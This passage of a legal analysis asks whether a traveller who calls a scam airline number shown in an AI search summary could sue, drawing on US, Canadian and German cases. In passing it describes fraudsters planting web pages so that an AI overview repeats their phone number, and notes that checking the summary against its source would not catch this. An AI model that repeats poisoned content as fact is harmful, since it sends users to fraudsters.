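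The traveller would first need to show that the search company owed users a duty to take care that its answers were accurate. American courts have been reluctant to impose such a duty on publishers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, and an appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book. Google could cite this decision, but only by comparing itself to a publisher of somebody else's work. If a court agreed with the Munich court that the summary is Google's own, Google would be more like the book's author, and the decision did not settle whether the author was liable.

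A Canadian decision is more encouraging for users. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. It saw no reason why he should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website. The decision may not extend to search companies, though. An airline has a direct relationship with its customer and knows its own fares, while a search company is answering a question about somebody else's business, usually for free.

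Under German law, the Munich court could prohibit the statements without finding Google careless, because an injunction against an interferer does not require fault. Damages usually do. The German Civil Code's general rule on negligence also protects interests such as health and property, but not money as such. Under another provision, someone who gives advice does not have to pay for losses from following it unless a contract, a civil wrong or another law makes them responsible. A traveller who paid a fraudster would therefore have a harder case than someone made ill by a false claim about a supplement. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they do not compensate purely financial losses either.

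To prove **fault**, the traveller would have to show that the company did less than a reasonable company would have done. A single planted page that got past good filters would be weak evidence. The claim would be stronger if the company already knew that fraudsters were targeting airline support numbers and could easily have checked the answer against the airline's official number, but did not.

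**Notice** works differently for a fraud victim than it did for the publishers in Munich. The publishers saw the false statement, complained, and went to court when the company failed to fix it. The traveller learns that the number is false only after paying, so a rule that makes the company liable only after notice helps the traveller only if someone else warned the company earlier. Suppose 40 people call a planted number, 10 before anyone reports it and 30 afterwards. The rule could help at most those 30. A general report about a campaign, such as Dark Sourcery, might show that the company knew of the danger, but a report that lists the number itself would be much stronger evidence.

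The Munich judges expected Google to compare its overview with the pages behind it. That check would have revealed that the law firm's article was about another company, but it would not catch a planted airline number, because the summary would match its source.

The traveller must also prove causation. The AI summary may have changed since, so they would need a screenshot, a saved conversation or the company's logs to show that it displayed the number. The company might argue that the traveller would have found the same number in an ordinary result below the summary. It could also blame the fraudster, whose crime was the immediate cause of the loss, though that argument would be weaker if the company had been warned about that very crime.

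Even a traveller who proved all this might recover only part of the loss, because many legal systems reduce damages when the victim was careless. The Munich court's view that users have little reason to check an overview would help the traveller, but the court was not ruling on how to divide a loss. Paying a stranger after several warning signs could count as careless even if trusting the number at first did not. Few people would sue a large company over an airline fee of a few hundred dollars anyway.

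Other parties may have better claims. In Germany an airline might seek an injunction, as the publishers did, but it would have to persuade the court that a wrong phone number damages its reputation or violates some other right. A trade mark claim could fail for the reasons the Berlin court gave. Consumer associations can also act without waiting for an individual victim. In the Hamm case, an association sued the clinic over its chatbot's statements, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer advice organisation. Such an injunction could protect future callers, but it would not repay people who had already lost money.
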